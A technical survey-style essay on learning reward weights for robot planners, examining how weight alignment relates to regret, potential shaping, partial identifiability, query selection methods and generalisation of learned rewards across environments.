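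Botros and colleagues use the geometry to choose which trajectories a robot should compute in advance. In a Dubins task with length and discomfort as features, evenly spaced weights produced many similar trajectories. Their method instead adds weights where an upper bound on the regret is highest. Even with two features and one robot, equal steps in weight do not reliably produce equal steps in loss.

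### Non-negative features

A ceiling on absolute regret doesn't guarantee a good relative reward, because the ceiling may be larger than the best achievable reward. A guarantee is possible if all features are non-negative and all weights, true and learned, are positive. It too is derived here. For each feature, divide the true weight by the learned one, and call the smallest of these ratios k_min and the largest k_max. Replacing the learned weights with the true ones multiplies every term of a trajectory's score by a number between k_min and k_max. Hence

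$$R(T', w^*) \ge k_{\min} R(T', w') \ge k_{\min} R(T^*, w') \ge \frac{k_{\min}}{k_{\max}} R(T^*, w^*)$$

where the middle step holds because the planner preferred T′. The relative reward is therefore at least k_min/k_max. For true weights (.5, .5) and learned weights (.4, .6), the ratios are 1.25 and .83, so the relative reward is at least .67 in any instance. P and Q gave .82. Trajectories with features (3, 0) and (0, 2) tie under the learned weights and earn 1.5 and 1 under the true ones, so the bound of .67 is tight. The same argument works for costs, with the fraction inverted, and in the Dubins example the lowest value was .92.

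This bound does not depend on the number of features or trajectories. If every learned weight is within 10 per cent of the true one, the relative reward is at least .9/1.1, or about .82.

Alignment is a poor indicator of k_min/k_max because the large weights dominate it. Suppose the true weights are (.99, .01) and the learned ones are (.999, .001). The alignment is .99996, but the second weight is too small by a factor of ten and the bound drops to .10. A feature with a small weight may still matter a great deal to the user in an instance where it takes large values. If its learned weight is 0, there is no guarantee.

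The limit on the loss also disappears when features can have mixed signs. Wilde and Alonso-Mora assume positive weights "without loss of generality", which is fair because a feature's sign can always be reversed. But the reversed feature may be negative, so requiring both weights and features to be positive is a real restriction. For example, a robot might choose between doing nothing, with features (0, 0), and a job with a benefit of 11 and a cost of 10, with features (11, −10). Under the weights (.5, .5), the job is worth .5. Under (.4, .6), it is worth −1.6, so a robot using those weights does nothing, and its relative reward under (.5, .5) is 0.

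Wilde and Alonso-Mora's other theorem is that a good relative reward in training guarantees nothing above 0 in a test. But for a fixed pair of positive weight vectors and non-negative features, the relative reward in every test is at least k_min/k_max, which is above 0. The theorem can therefore hold only if features have mixed signs, some learned weights are 0, or the estimates can be arbitrarily far out of proportion.

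### Units and offsets

Alignment also depends on the units used to measure the features. Suppose a programmer converts feature 2 from metres to centimetres, which makes its values 100 times larger. Its weight must then be 100 times smaller to keep the rewards the same, so the true weights change from (.5, .5) to (.5, .005) and the learned weights from (.4, .6) to (.4, .006). Alignment rises from .981 to .99999, even though every trajectory scores the same as before, the planner makes the same choices and the user loses the same reward.

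Changing the units affects the ceiling D√(1 − α²) much less than it affects the alignment α, because D changes too. For P and Q, the new units raise the diameter D from about 14M to about 900M, but with the true weights at their new length of .5, the ceiling rises only from 1.97M to 2.25M. An alignment figure is therefore of little use for judging regret without the size of the feature set in the same units. The ratio k_min/k_max does not change at all, because the conversion divides both weights for a feature by the same number.

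Units also affect the shape of the feature set. If the planner can reach every point of a disc, stretching the second feature tenfold turns the disc into an ellipse. With true weights of (.5, .5), the estimates (.4, .6) and (.6, .4) still have the same alignment, but on this ellipse the second loses 2.2 times as much as the first. Alignment would again be a perfect indicator if calculated after undoing the stretch. Dividing each feature by its range before learning roughly does this and makes alignment figures easier to compare between tasks.

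Relative reward has a similar weakness, since adding a constant to every reward changes it. Subtracting the worst trajectory's reward from both numbers first removes this offset. But with only two trajectories, as with P and Q, the relative reward of a wrong choice is then always 0.

### Visit frequencies as features

So far the features have described whole trajectories. In a Markov decision process the reward often comes as a table instead, with one number for each action in each state. Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, use a standard result that gives such tables the same geometry. For a policy π, they count how often it takes each action in each state, discounting a visit at step t by γᵗ:

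$$\eta^\pi(s,a) = \sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t \Pr(s_t = s, a_t = a) \qquad J_R(\pi) = \eta^\pi \cdot R$$

The expected return J is the dot product of the visit frequencies and the rewards, so the visit frequencies serve as features and the rewards as weights. With finitely many states and actions, the frequency vectors of all policies form a polytope. Each corner is the frequency vector of a deterministic policy, which always takes the same action in the same state.

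Visit frequencies are bounded because they add up to 1/(1 − γ). Karwowski and colleagues bound the diameter of the polytope by 2/(1 − γ). Because the frequencies are never negative, the tighter bound √2/(1 − γ) also holds, which is about 14 for γ = .9 and 141 for γ = .99. For reward tables of length 1, regret therefore has a finite upper bound at each alignment below 1, as long as the discount factor is fixed. This bound rises with γ, so a long horizon plays the same role as M in the two-trajectory construction.

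Some differences between two reward tables don't affect how they rank policies. In a process with two states and two actions, the table has four entries, but the polytope is only two-dimensional. Karwowski and colleagues therefore project both tables onto the space the polytope spans before measuring the angle between them. This angle is 0 exactly when both rewards rank all policies in the same order. The sine bound still holds with the projected true reward in place of the true weights.

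When an algorithm starts optimising an imperfect learned reward, the policy moves in the direction of that reward. The true reward also rises if the projected angle between the two rewards is below 90 degrees. Once the policy reaches a side of the polytope, it has to move along that side, which can take it away from what the user wants. In a two-state example, three training runs each ended in one of two corners, depending on the angle between the rewards.

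Karwowski and colleagues tested how common this is by generating grid worlds, random processes and trees, and training policies on mixtures of the true reward and a second random one. The true reward rose and then fell in 19.3 per cent of the experiments. Some mixtures were close to the true reward and others were quite different from it, so this figure is not the rate for well-aligned rewards. It also does not measure how often policies incur regret, since a run in which the true reward never falls can still end far from the best policy.

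They also prove when a switch between two policies is safe. Suppose training moves from policy A to policy B and gains learned reward. If the true reward R₀ is within an angle θ of the learned reward R₁, with θ at most 90 degrees, it can rank A above B only if

$$\frac{J_{R_1}(\pi_B) - J_{R_1}(\pi_A)}{\lVert \eta^{\pi_B} - \eta^{\pi_A} \rVert} < \sin(\theta)\,\lVert M R_1 \rVert$$

where M is the projection. A switch is therefore safe if it gains enough learned reward for the distance it covers. The test needs a limit on the angle but not the true reward itself. It relies only on the linear structure, so it also works for P and Q. Switching from P to Q gains M under the learned weights and covers a distance of 14.2M, a rate of .07. This is enough to make Q a safe choice if the alignment is known to be above about .995. At .98, the rate would have to be .14.

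Stopping training at the first unsafe step prevented every fall in true reward in the experiments. However, it lost between 10 and 44 per cent of the reward on average, depending on the environment, because the rule stops training as soon as any reward within the permitted angle might fall. The loss was smaller when this angle was small.

Proposition 5 of the paper also needs a correction. It limits the regret, for rewards of length 1, to D − d cos θ, where D is the diameter and d is the distance the policy has moved. The proof assumes that the whole path runs parallel to the learned reward, but this is true only until the path first meets a side. In a long, thin polytope of length L, a policy can start near one end and move to the other while the true reward is slightly higher at the end where it started. If the two rewards have an alignment of .98 and tilt equally to opposite sides of the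 short direction, the regret is about .1L, which is above the proposition's limit of .02L but within the sine bound of .2L.

### Directions that the data barely cover

All the bounds so far take the size of the weight error as given. An algorithm that learns from comparisons usually makes larger errors in some directions than in others, and the planner may choose the options whose estimated rewards are most wrong. *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2023) studies this problem for linear rewards with bounded features and weights. The learner uses maximum likelihood, picking the weights that make the person's answers most probable.

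For n comparisons, write xᵢ for the difference between the feature vectors in comparison i. Zhu and colleagues measure the error in the weights by

$$\lVert w' - w^* \rVert_\Sigma = \sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \big((w' - w^*) \cdot x_i\big)^2}$$

This is the typical error in the reward gaps between the options the person compared. It provably shrinks roughly as 1/√n. A direction that few comparisons tested barely affects the average, so the weights can remain badly wrong in that direction.

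The first inequality of this section explains why that matters. If the comparisons cover every direction at least a little, one can split its right-hand side into two factors:

$$\text{regret} \le \lVert w^* - w' \rVert_\Sigma \times \lVert \phi(T^*) - \phi(T') \rVert_{\Sigma^{-1}}$$

The second factor is large when the comparisons provide little information about the difference between the best trajectory and the chosen one. More data reduces the first factor, but if all the new comparisons are of the same kind, the second can grow as fast as the first shrinks.

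Zhu and colleagues prove that this can happen with four actions and the true weights (−1, .1, .9).

| Action | Features | True reward |
|---|---|---|
| a₁ | (1, 1, 0) | −.9 |
| a₂ | (1, 0, 0) | −1 |
| a₃ | (0, 0, 0) | 0 |
| a₄ | (0, 1, 0) | .1 |

All but one of the n comparisons are between a₁ and a₂, which differ only in the second feature. Only the remaining comparison, between a₂ and a₃, gives evidence about the first feature. Under the noisy choice rule, the person answers it wrongly with a probability of about 27 per cent. When that happens, maximum likelihood normally gives the first feature a positive weight, and a greedy policy, which takes the action with the highest learned reward, picks a₁ or a₂ instead of a₄ and loses at least 1. More comparisons between a₁ and a₂ add no evidence about the first feature, so the expected loss stays above 0.1 for any n.

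The published proof assumes more than 500 comparisons at one step, although the theorem is stated for any n above 1. The gap is harmless because, within the limits that Zhu and colleagues set on the weights, the first weight can be zero or negative after the wrong answer only if a₁ wins at least about 80 per cent of its comparisons with a₂. Its true win rate is 52 per cent, and with fewer than seven comparisons in total, the weight is positive even if a₁ wins every comparison with a₂.

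Alignment would reveal this failure. If the comparisons of a₁ and a₂ recover the second weight exactly and the single wrong answer pushes the first weight as high as the limits allow, the alignment is about −.99, but the data-weighted error with 500 comparisons is only about .11. A learner can therefore look accurate on the kind of question it has been asked while its weights point almost the opposite way from the user's.

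Zhu and colleagues propose pessimism as a remedy. The learner keeps every weight vector that is consistent with the data within a margin of error, scores each policy by its lowest value under those vectors, and chooses the policy with the highest score. In the example, the deduction from the estimated value of a₁ and a₂ stays roughly constant as n grows, because only one comparison supports their first feature, while the deduction for a₄ shrinks as 1/√n. In a simulation with 10 to 500 comparisons and 100 repetitions at each size, the pessimistic policy's loss tended to 0 but the greedy policy's did not, although both used the same estimated weights.

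Two policies can therefore have the same learned weights, and hence the same alignment, but differ in quality because they treat uncertainty differently. The pessimistic guarantee requires good coverage of only the best policy, whereas the greedy bound above also depends on the option that the planner wrongly picks. Zhu and colleagues extend the guarantee to Markov decision processes with known transitions by using visit frequencies in place of single actions. But if the comparisons barely cover the best policy, pessimism lowers its estimated value along with those of bad policies, and the guarantee becomes too weak to be useful.

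## Why different weights can produce the same behaviour

In the choice between P and Q, the estimate (1, 0) had an alignment of only .71, but the planner still picked the right trajectory. Weights that look wrong can therefore still produce a good policy. Some causes of this apply to every planning instance, while others apply to only one.

### Scale and potential shaping

Multiplying all weights by the same positive number leaves the user's ranking of trajectories unchanged. Under the noisy choice rule, however, a longer weight vector makes the user's answers more consistent. If two trajectories differ by 1 in reward, a simulated user picks the better one 73 per cent of the time. Doubling the weights raises this to 88 per cent.

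Potential shaping is a less obvious change, and it applies to rewards for single steps. It assigns a number Φ(s), the potential, to each state s and adds a discounted difference of potentials to the reward for moving from s to s′ with action a:

$$R'(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

Terminal states, where the task ends, have a potential of 0. With finitely many states and a discount factor below 1, the additions along any trajectory sum to

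$$\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\big(\gamma\Phi(s_{t+1})-\Phi(s_t)\big) = -\Phi(s_0)$$

because every potential after the first enters once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. All trajectories from the same start therefore change by the same amount, and so do the expected returns of all policies. The optimal policies stay the same, and so does the regret of every other policy.

In *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) proved that adding a potential-based shaping reward leaves the optimal policy unchanged. They also proved that any other reward added to the transitions makes the wrong policy optimal in some environment, so a designer who knows nothing about the environment can rely only on potential-based shaping.

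Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, a set of lecture slides on their paper, gives the example of a bicycle with four positions in a row before a goal. Each move gives a reward of −1, and reaching the goal gives 100. If a designer adds 3 to the reward for every forward move to speed up learning, going forward and back gives 2 − 1 = 1, so without discounting the bicycle gets more reward by moving back and forth forever than by reaching the goal. If the designer instead uses potentials that rise by 3 from each position to the next, a forward move still gains 3 but a backward move loses 3, so the round trip gives −2, as it did originally.

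Shaping can make a reward look like the opposite of the original. In the same example with γ = .9, suppose the potential is 300 at all four positions and 0 at the goal. The reward is now −1 + 270 − 300 = −31 for each ordinary move and −200 for reaching the goal. If we treat the rewards of the seven possible moves as weights, the alignment between the old and new rewards is −.93. From the first position, the return falls from about 70 to −230 for going straight to the goal and from −10 to −310 for shuttling, so going to the goal is still better by about 80.

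Karwowski and colleagues project reward tables before measuring angles for this reason. In their process with two states and two actions, the projection removes two dimensions, which correspond to the potentials of the two states.

### Features that vary together

Rewards that are weighted sums of trajectory features have a similar ambiguity. Two weight vectors rank all available trajectories in the same order if, for some positive number c,

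$$w' = c\,w^* + v \quad\text{with}\quad v \cdot (\phi(P)-\phi(Q)) = 0 \text{ for all available } P, Q$$

Adding the vector v to the weights changes the reward of every trajectory by the same amount. Such a nonzero v exists whenever some weighted combination of the features has the same value on all available trajectories.

Suppose the reward function for a robot on a hilly site penalises two features, the metres the robot climbs and the metres it descends. If the goal lies 10 metres above the start, the robot climbs 10 metres more than it descends on every route.

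| Route | Climb | Descent | Cost with (.5, .5) | Cost with (1, 0) | Cost with (0, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 12 | 2 | 7 | 12 | 2 |
| B | 30 | 20 | 25 | 30 | 20 |

Route A is better by 18 under all three sets of weights. The vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1) are perpendicular, so their alignment is 0, but they rank all routes identically. This is potential shaping without discounting, with height as the potential. The rankings match for any start and goal unless the robot can choose between destinations at different heights.

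Other dependencies hold only in particular instances. If a robot drives at constant speed, travel time is proportional to path length, so no behaviour can reveal how the user divides the total weight between them. If part of the building has a lower speed limit, time and length are no longer proportional, and the division can affect behaviour.

### One best trajectory for many weights

Two sets of weights can also rank the trajectories differently and still agree on the best one. The equivalence region of a trajectory T contains every weight vector w for which w · (φ(T) − φ(S)) ≥ 0 for each alternative S. Each alternative adds one flat boundary, and the weights can vary within these boundaries without making T suboptimal.

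The warehouse robot should take the 40-second shortcut with two crossings instead of the 60-second detour if each crossing counts as less than 10 extra seconds. If the user counts a crossing as 0.1 seconds and the robot has learned 9, the alignment is only 0.21, but the robot still correctly takes the shortcut. If the user counts a crossing as 11 seconds, the same estimate of 9 has an alignment of 0.9998, but the robot takes the wrong route.

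A large region of the weight space can produce the same behaviour even when there are many weights. In their 2020 maximum-regret study, Wilde and colleagues used a route-planning task with 19 weights, one for each of 18 marked areas and one for travel time. Sampling these weights gave them between 5 and 32 different paths for each pair of start and goal. Many of the weights hardly matter in a given task. For example, if the best route already avoids an area, increasing the penalty on that area doesn't change the route.

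In the same study, Wilde and colleagues measured errors in two ways:

$$\text{weight error} = \tfrac{1}{2}\big(1-\alpha(w', w^*)\big) \qquad \text{path error} = \frac{c(T', w^*)}{c(T^*, w^*)} - 1$$

where c(T, w) is the weighted cost of trajectory T. The nearly discrete path errors of their 3,000 random weight vectors for a simulated car suggest that many weights shared a few kinds of path. The planner may have contributed to this grouping. In the driving experiments, Wilde and colleagues used a local optimiser that sometimes returned poor paths, and they replaced its answer whenever a stored path was better. If they also did so for the 3,000 weights, some groups may consist of weights for which the planner returned the same stored path.

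### What unlimited data can determine

If several rewards would produce exactly the same data, more data of that kind cannot distinguish them. The reward is then only partially identifiable. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, treat a data source as a function f from rewards to data. With unlimited data, a learner can find some R′ with f(R′) = f(R\*), but it cannot narrow the choice further. If g is the function that turns a reward into whatever the developer needs, such as an optimal policy, the data are sufficient when

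$$f(R') = f(R^*) \;\Rightarrow\; g(R') = g(R^*)$$

They derive which rewards remain possible for each of several sources, in Markov decision processes where the reward can depend on the state, the action and the next state. "Noisy" below means that choices follow the exponential rule exactly, at a known noise level.

| Data source | Changes to the reward that the data cannot reveal |
|---|---|
| The full optimal policy, with every optimal action in every state | any change that keeps the same actions optimal |
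| A full noisy policy, in which better actions are exponentially more likely | potential shaping; moving reward between an action's possible outcomes while its expected reward stays the same |
| Noisy comparisons of trajectory fragments | changes to impossible transitions |
| Noisy comparisons of whole trajectories | potential shaping with equal potentials at all starting states; changes to unreachable transitions |
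| Error-free comparisons of fragments | positive scaling and changes to impossible transitions; in some environments, any change that preserves the order of single rewards and leaves zeros at zero |
| Error-free comparisons of whole trajectories | at least positive scaling, shaping with equal potentials at all starting states, and changes to unreachable transitions |

For error-free comparisons of whole trajectories, Skalse and colleagues leave the exact class open. For optimal demonstrations, they describe the class with a function Ψ that gives each state a new value. A changed reward R′ belongs to the class if some Ψ satisfies

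$$\mathbb{E}\big[R'(s,a,S') + \gamma\Psi(S')\big] \le \Psi(s)$$

for every state and action, with equality exactly for the actions that were optimal before. S′ is the random next state. Actions that were not optimal can fall short of Ψ(s) by any amount, so perfect demonstrations don't reveal whether a mistake costs the user 1 or 1,000. Demonstrations sampled as trajectories reveal even less, since they cover only the states that the demonstrator visits.

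Noise in a user's choices can make the data more informative. Under the noisy choice rule, the logarithm of the odds of choosing P over Q equals the difference between their rewards. If a user picks P 73 per cent of the time, the learner can infer that P's reward is higher by 1. If the user always picked the better trajectory, the learner could infer only which one was better. However, estimating the difference this way requires the noise to follow the rule exactly and the user to answer each question many times. If the learner doesn't know how noisy the user is, it cannot recover the scale of the reward.

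In a fixed environment, most of these sources are enough to find an optimal policy, because the reward changes they can't detect don't affect which policies are best. Skalse and colleagues name error-free comparisons as the exception when outcomes are random. Suppose one action earns 5 for certain and a second earns 0 or 8 with equal probability. The first is better, because the second earns 4 on average. Raising the 8 to 12 keeps the three outcomes in the same order, so error-free comparisons between them give the same results. But the second action now earns 6 on average, so it is better than the first.

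Within a single environment, most of the sources leave similar ambiguities, so combining them may help little. Skalse and colleagues prove that two sources together are more informative than either alone if each rules out something the other cannot, and they suggest using data from several environments. They also show that a reward that is good enough in one environment can fail almost completely in another with different dynamics.

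### Choosing among the remaining rewards

After the data have narrowed the possible rewards to a set, the robot still has to choose how to act. According to Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, most existing methods pick an arbitrary reward from this set and optimise it as if it were the true one. They also object that the test by Skalse and colleagues gives only a yes or no. The data fail the test if even one remaining reward leads to a worse policy, however trivial the loss.

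Their proposal is to choose the option whose largest possible loss is smallest:

$$x = \arg\min_{x'} \max_{r \in \mathcal{R}} L(r, x')$$

Here 𝓡 is the set of rewards consistent with the feedback, and L(r, x′) is the loss from choosing x′ if r is the true reward. When x′ is a policy for the robot, this loss is its regret. The largest loss that x can still incur measures how uninformative the feedback is for the task. If that loss is too large, the developer needs more feedback or must accept a weaker guarantee.

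In choosing between P and Q, suppose the feedback shows only that the first weight lies between .44 and .5. Choosing P loses the user at most .2M (at a weight of .44), while choosing Q can lose M (at .5). Minimising the largest loss therefore selects P, whereas picking an arbitrary weight in the range could give .44, which selects Q. The pessimism of Zhu and colleagues also guards against the worst case, but it maximises the lowest reward, so it can lead to a different choice.

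Lazzati and Metelli implemented their rule for estimating how much better one policy is than another under the true reward, a narrower task than planning. Their algorithm finds the smallest and largest differences consistent with the feedback and returns the midpoint. In a small example, an agent drives along a three-lane road with a ball, a square and a triangle on it. A simulated user values these at .7, .1 and .2 and prefers always steering right to always steering left by .39. One demonstration and five comparisons were consistent with any difference from −.62 to 1.02, so they did not determine which policy the user preferred. The algorithm returned .2, which was off by .19 and could have been off by at most .82. With an arbitrary reward consistent with the feedback, the largest possible error was about 1.64.

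The factor of two comes from choosing the midpoint of a range. It limits the worst case, but an arbitrary reward can still be closer by luck.

### Choosing questions

The ambiguity also matters for data collection, because answers that narrow down the weights may have no effect on the robot's behaviour. Many methods choose the question with the highest information gain. For a question C about two trajectories, a possible answer y and the data D so far, they maximise

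$$I(y; w \mid C, D) = H(w \mid D) - \mathbb{E}_{y}\big[H(w \mid D, C, y)\big]$$

The entropy H measures how uncertain the learner is about the weights, so the chosen question is the one that should reduce this uncertainty most.

Suppose the planner can choose from four trajectories, P = (11, 0), Q = (0, 9), (3, 0) and (0, 7), and the learner knows only that the first weight lies between .5 and .9. P is optimal throughout this range. A question comparing (3, 0) and (0, 7), which tie at .7, would halve the range and provide a full bit of information. But the planner would never choose either of them, so the answer is useless for this task.

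Wilde and colleagues instead ask about pairs of trajectories for which a mistake would be expensive. For two candidate weight vectors, w_P with optimal trajectory P and w_Q with optimal trajectory Q, they define regret as a ratio of costs:

$$r(w_P, w_Q) = \frac{c(P, w_Q)}{c(Q, w_Q)}$$

In the warehouse, if the robot believes that a crossing counts as 1 second but the user's figure is 100, the shortcut costs 240 instead of 60, so the ratio is 4. The method shows the user the pair that maximises

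$$\Pr(w_P \mid D)\,\Pr(w_Q \mid D)\,\big(r(w_P, w_Q) + r(w_Q, w_P)\big)$$

The probabilities prevent questions about weights that earlier answers have made implausible. Finding the exact maximum is hard, so Wilde and colleagues sample weights and plan a trajectory for each. This requires a planner that can handle many different weights, and such a planner isn't available for every task.

Ellis, Ghosal and colleagues (2024), in *A Generalized Acquisition Function for Preference-based Reward Learning*, avoid this requirement. They let the designer choose a function f that measures how similar two rewards are, and ask the question that maximises

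$$\sum_{y \in C} \frac{\mathbb{E}_{w,w'}\big[\Pr(y \mid C, w)\,\Pr(y \mid C, w')\,f(R_w, R_{w'})\big]}{\mathbb{E}_{w}\big[\Pr(y \mid C, w)\big]}$$

The expectations are over the learner's current beliefs. For each possible answer, the formula calculates how similar two rewards drawn from the updated beliefs would be on average, and weights the result by the probability of that answer. If f depends only on how rewards rank trajectories, a question that only separates rewards with the same ranking has no value. Information gain is the special case where f is the logarithm of the updated probability of the weights.

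### Experiments with maximum regret

Wilde and colleagues compared maximum regret with information gain on three simulated tasks. Two involved a car on a three-lane road with another vehicle. The first had four features (heading, position in the lane, speed and distance to the other vehicle), and the second added more, such as acceleration and minimum speed. The third was the route-planning task with 19 weights. A simulated user answered 10 questions for each method, and Wilde and colleagues repeated each experiment 200 times.

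| Task | Weight error | Path error |
|---|---|---|
| Car, four features | lower with information gain | maximum regret ahead between questions 2 and 8, information gain slightly ahead in the last two |
| Car, more features | little progress with either | maximum regret close to 0 by question 8; information gain at a median of about .05 after question 10 |
| Route planning | equally poor with both | maximum regret at 0 in nearly all runs after 5 questions; information gain at a mean of about .15 at question 8 |

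The route-planning result shows that weights that look wrong can still produce good behaviour. The two methods had equally large weight errors, but one almost always found the user's preferred path. Finding it so quickly is plausible because five error-free answers can distinguish up to 32 paths. Fixing the scale leaves 18 free weights, and locating each to within a hundredth of its range would take at least 120 such answers.

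The path-error comparison favours maximum regret by design, because maximum regret selects questions based on the same quantity that path error measures. In the driving tasks, information gain selected questions from 500,000 pairs of random paths and maximum regret from 40,000 pairs of optimal paths, but Wilde and colleagues report that giving information gain optimal paths did not change the results. In route planning, both methods used the same paths.

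Maximum regret also produced easier questions in the driving tasks. The simulated user answered correctly with an average probability of .94, compared with .84 for the other method, in the first task, and .96 compared with .92 in the second. Pairs with high regret differ a lot in cost, which makes the simulated user's answers more reliable. In route planning, the probability was .99 for both methods.

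Wilde and colleagues also tested which error better predicts performance in other scenarios. They drew 40 users and 200 estimates for each user, calculated both errors in a training scenario, and compared them with the path error in test scenarios. For the car, they created five test scenarios by moving the other vehicle's starting position.

| Task | Correlation of training path error with test path error | Correlation of weight error with test path error |
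|---|---|---|
| Car, four features | .92 | .28 |
| Car, more features | .80 | .27 |
| Route planning | none | none |

In the driving tasks, path error was a much better predictor than weight error. However, the training and test scenarios for the first task differed only in where one other vehicle started, so similar errors in both are unsurprising. In route planning, each feature describes one part of the building, and a new start and goal make different areas relevant, so path error has no advantage over weight error.

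### Experiments with a chosen similarity measure

Ellis and colleagues tested their method on learning a reward in one domain for use in another. They used three versions of f, each of which compares two rewards. The first measures how well each reward predicts the choices that the other implies. The second is based on EPIC, a reward distance. The third scores a fixed set of trajectories under each reward, converts the scores into choice probabilities, and measures the distance between the two lists of probabilities.

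In the first experiment, trajectories had 15 random features, 10 of which were distributed differently in the target domain. Ellis and colleagues drew 50 true weight vectors at random. The second experiment simulated a robot arm feeding a patient. The learner asked questions about one model of arm and had to learn a reward for another, where the reward was the negative distance between the spoon and an unknown goal. The third experiment used sentiment and readability scores as features of comments from a Reddit forum on veterinary questions, and tested the learned rewards on comments from a philosophy forum. Simulated users answered about 95 per cent of questions in line with their rewards.

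The new methods beat information gain in all three experiments. In the first, each version of f did best on its own metric. On the Reddit comments, the version based on predicted choices eventually also did best on the metric based on choice probabilities. Choosing questions one at a time to optimise a metric therefore doesn't guarantee the best final score on that metric.

Ellis and colleagues claim in their introduction an improvement of "up to 85%" over the state of the art in learning rewards that transfer to new domains. This is their largest improvement, and they don't say which experiment or metric it comes from. All of their metrics compare the learned reward with the true one through predicted choices, choice probabilities or EPIC. None measures the true reward a robot collects, so the figure doesn't mean that behaviour improved by 85% or that users had to answer 85% fewer questions.

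The new methods also have an advantage in the comparison besides their focus on behaviour. They calculate f on trajectories from the target domain, while information gain doesn't use that domain. The experiments don't separate the benefit of ignoring irrelevant weights from the benefit of knowing where the robot will work.

### The case for exact weights

If the features can vary freely, only an alignment of exactly 1 guarantees the best trajectory in every instance, as the construction with the zero trajectory and S showed. If features always vary together, as climb and descent do, the learned weights don't have to be exact, but they still have to match the true weights in every direction that can affect a choice.

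Correct behaviour in one task does not show that the estimated weights are accurate. Any estimate with a first weight above .45, including (1, 0), chooses correctly between P and Q. Another task might offer the trajectories (9M, 0) and (0, 11M). The user, whose weights are (.5, .5), prefers the second, but (1, 0) selects the first, which is worth M less to the user. An estimate is right in both tasks only if its first weight is between .45 and .55. Each additional task can narrow this range, so a robot that has to work almost anywhere needs almost exact weights.

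The driving experiment supports this argument within its five test scenarios. Wilde and colleagues found that estimates with a weight error of at most .01 (an alignment of at least .98) gave the best path in every scenario. Estimates with larger errors gave widely varying results, so a larger error was little help in predicting how the car would drive.

Exact weights also matter when the goal is to learn what a person wants. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) distinguishes this use from imitation, where the learned reward can differ from the demonstrator's as long as it helps to reproduce the behaviour. When the goal is to understand someone's preferences, the learned reward has to match the real one as closely as possible, even where the difference would not change the robot's actions.

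## Why reward in one environment may not predict reward in another

In the Dubins example, one estimate lost more reward in the first planning instance and the other lost more in the second. Theorem 2 of Wilde and Alonso-Mora covers the worst case. If the relative reward for true weights w\* and an estimate w′ lies between δ and 1 in a training instance, for some δ < 1, there are test instances in which it has no lower bound tighter than 0. This is true however close δ is to 1, so even a perfect training score guarantees nothing about the test.

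### From a perfect score to a score of .01

A small example, worked out here from the definitions, shows why reward in one environment may not predict reward in another. Suppose the training instance has three trajectories with features (3, 3), (2, 1) and (1, 2). The first is best on both features, so the planner picks it under any positive weights, and every such estimate earns a relative reward of 1. The test instance has two other trajectories.

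| Trajectory | Features | Score under true weights (.5, .5) | Score under learned weights (.4, .6) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 1) | 1 | 1 |
| B | (−5, 5.02) | .01 | 1.012 |

The planner picks B, so the relative reward falls from 1 to .01. If the second feature of B is 5 + 2ε, B scores ε under the true weights and 1 + 1.2ε under the learned ones. The planner then picks B for any ε above 0, and the relative reward is ε, so it can be made arbitrarily close to 0.

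The example only works if B has a negative feature, because with non-negative features the relative reward of this estimate could not fall below .67, the bound derived earlier from the ratios of the weights. Negative features make sense when they measure a change, such as minutes gained or lost against a timetable, but they also allow negative rewards. With features (−6, 5.9), B would score −.05 under the true weights and 1.14 under the learned ones, giving a relative reward of −.05. Relative reward therefore has a lower limit of 0 only if the true rewards are non-negative or have been rescaled.

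Training in several instances doesn't remove the problem. Any estimate with a first weight between .45 and .55 passes both tasks at the end of the previous section, including (.46, .54). In a test between (1, 1) and (−12.5, 12.52), an agent using this estimate selects the second trajectory, which is again worth only .01 to the user. As with Theorem 1, when the error is smaller, the features must be larger to cause the same loss, here about 2.5 times as large as before.

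Reward in one instance can fail to predict reward in another even when neither instance is extreme. Wilde and Alonso-Mora plotted the collected reward against the learned weights in their two Dubins instances, which differed only in the position of the goal, and the curves had very little in common. In their larger experiments, training reward was a weak predictor of test reward in two of three robot tasks.

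### Features that never vary in training

If a feature has the same value on every trajectory available in the training environment, training there cannot determine the feature's weight. In a new environment where the feature varies, that weight alone may determine which trajectory is best.

*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) illustrates this with a robot that has to reach a target quickly and stay off the grass. Its designer expects only grass and dirt, so she doesn't think about lava. Because there is no lava in her training environment, the weight her reward gives to lava has no effect on the robot's behaviour there. When the robot later meets lava, it may go straight through it under the same reward.

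Their remedy is to treat the designed weights w′ as evidence about the true weights w\*, and to interpret that evidence in the context of the training environment. They assume that a designer is more likely to choose weights that produce good behaviour there:

$$\Pr(w' \mid w^*) \propto \exp\big(\beta \, w^* \cdot \bar\phi(w')\big)$$

Here φ̄(w′) is the average feature vector of the behaviour that w′ produces in training, and β represents how good the designer is at choosing w′. If training contains no lava, the lava entry of φ̄(w′) is 0 for every w′, so the designer's choice gives the robot no evidence about the true weight on lava.

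The robot then plans for the worst case among the plausible weights. In an invented example, one route takes 10 steps on dirt, and another takes 6 steps and crosses 2 cells of an unfamiliar material. Each step costs 1, and the weight on the material could be anything from −10 to 10. In the worst case, the short route scores −26 and the long one −10, so the robot takes the long one. It would take the long route even if the material were gold, with a true weight of 10, and the short route would actually score 14. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that their robot avoids good surprises as well as bad ones.

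Worst-case planning also depends on where the features' zero point is set. If all features of one option are 0, that option scores 0 under any weights, and an alternative is chosen only if it scores above 0 under every plausible weight vector. Shifting the features so that the alternative scores 0 instead can reverse the choice. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tried several reference points and got the best results with the average feature values from training.

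They tested the method in grid worlds. The training maps were 70 per cent dirt and 30 per cent grass, and lava covered 5 per cent of the test maps. Robots that used the inference entered lava less often than robots that took the designed reward literally. They also did so in a harder version without a lava feature, where the robot had only 50 raw measurements for each cell. But when a classifier first sorted each cell into dirt, grass or target, all methods did worse, because the classifier could label lava as a target.

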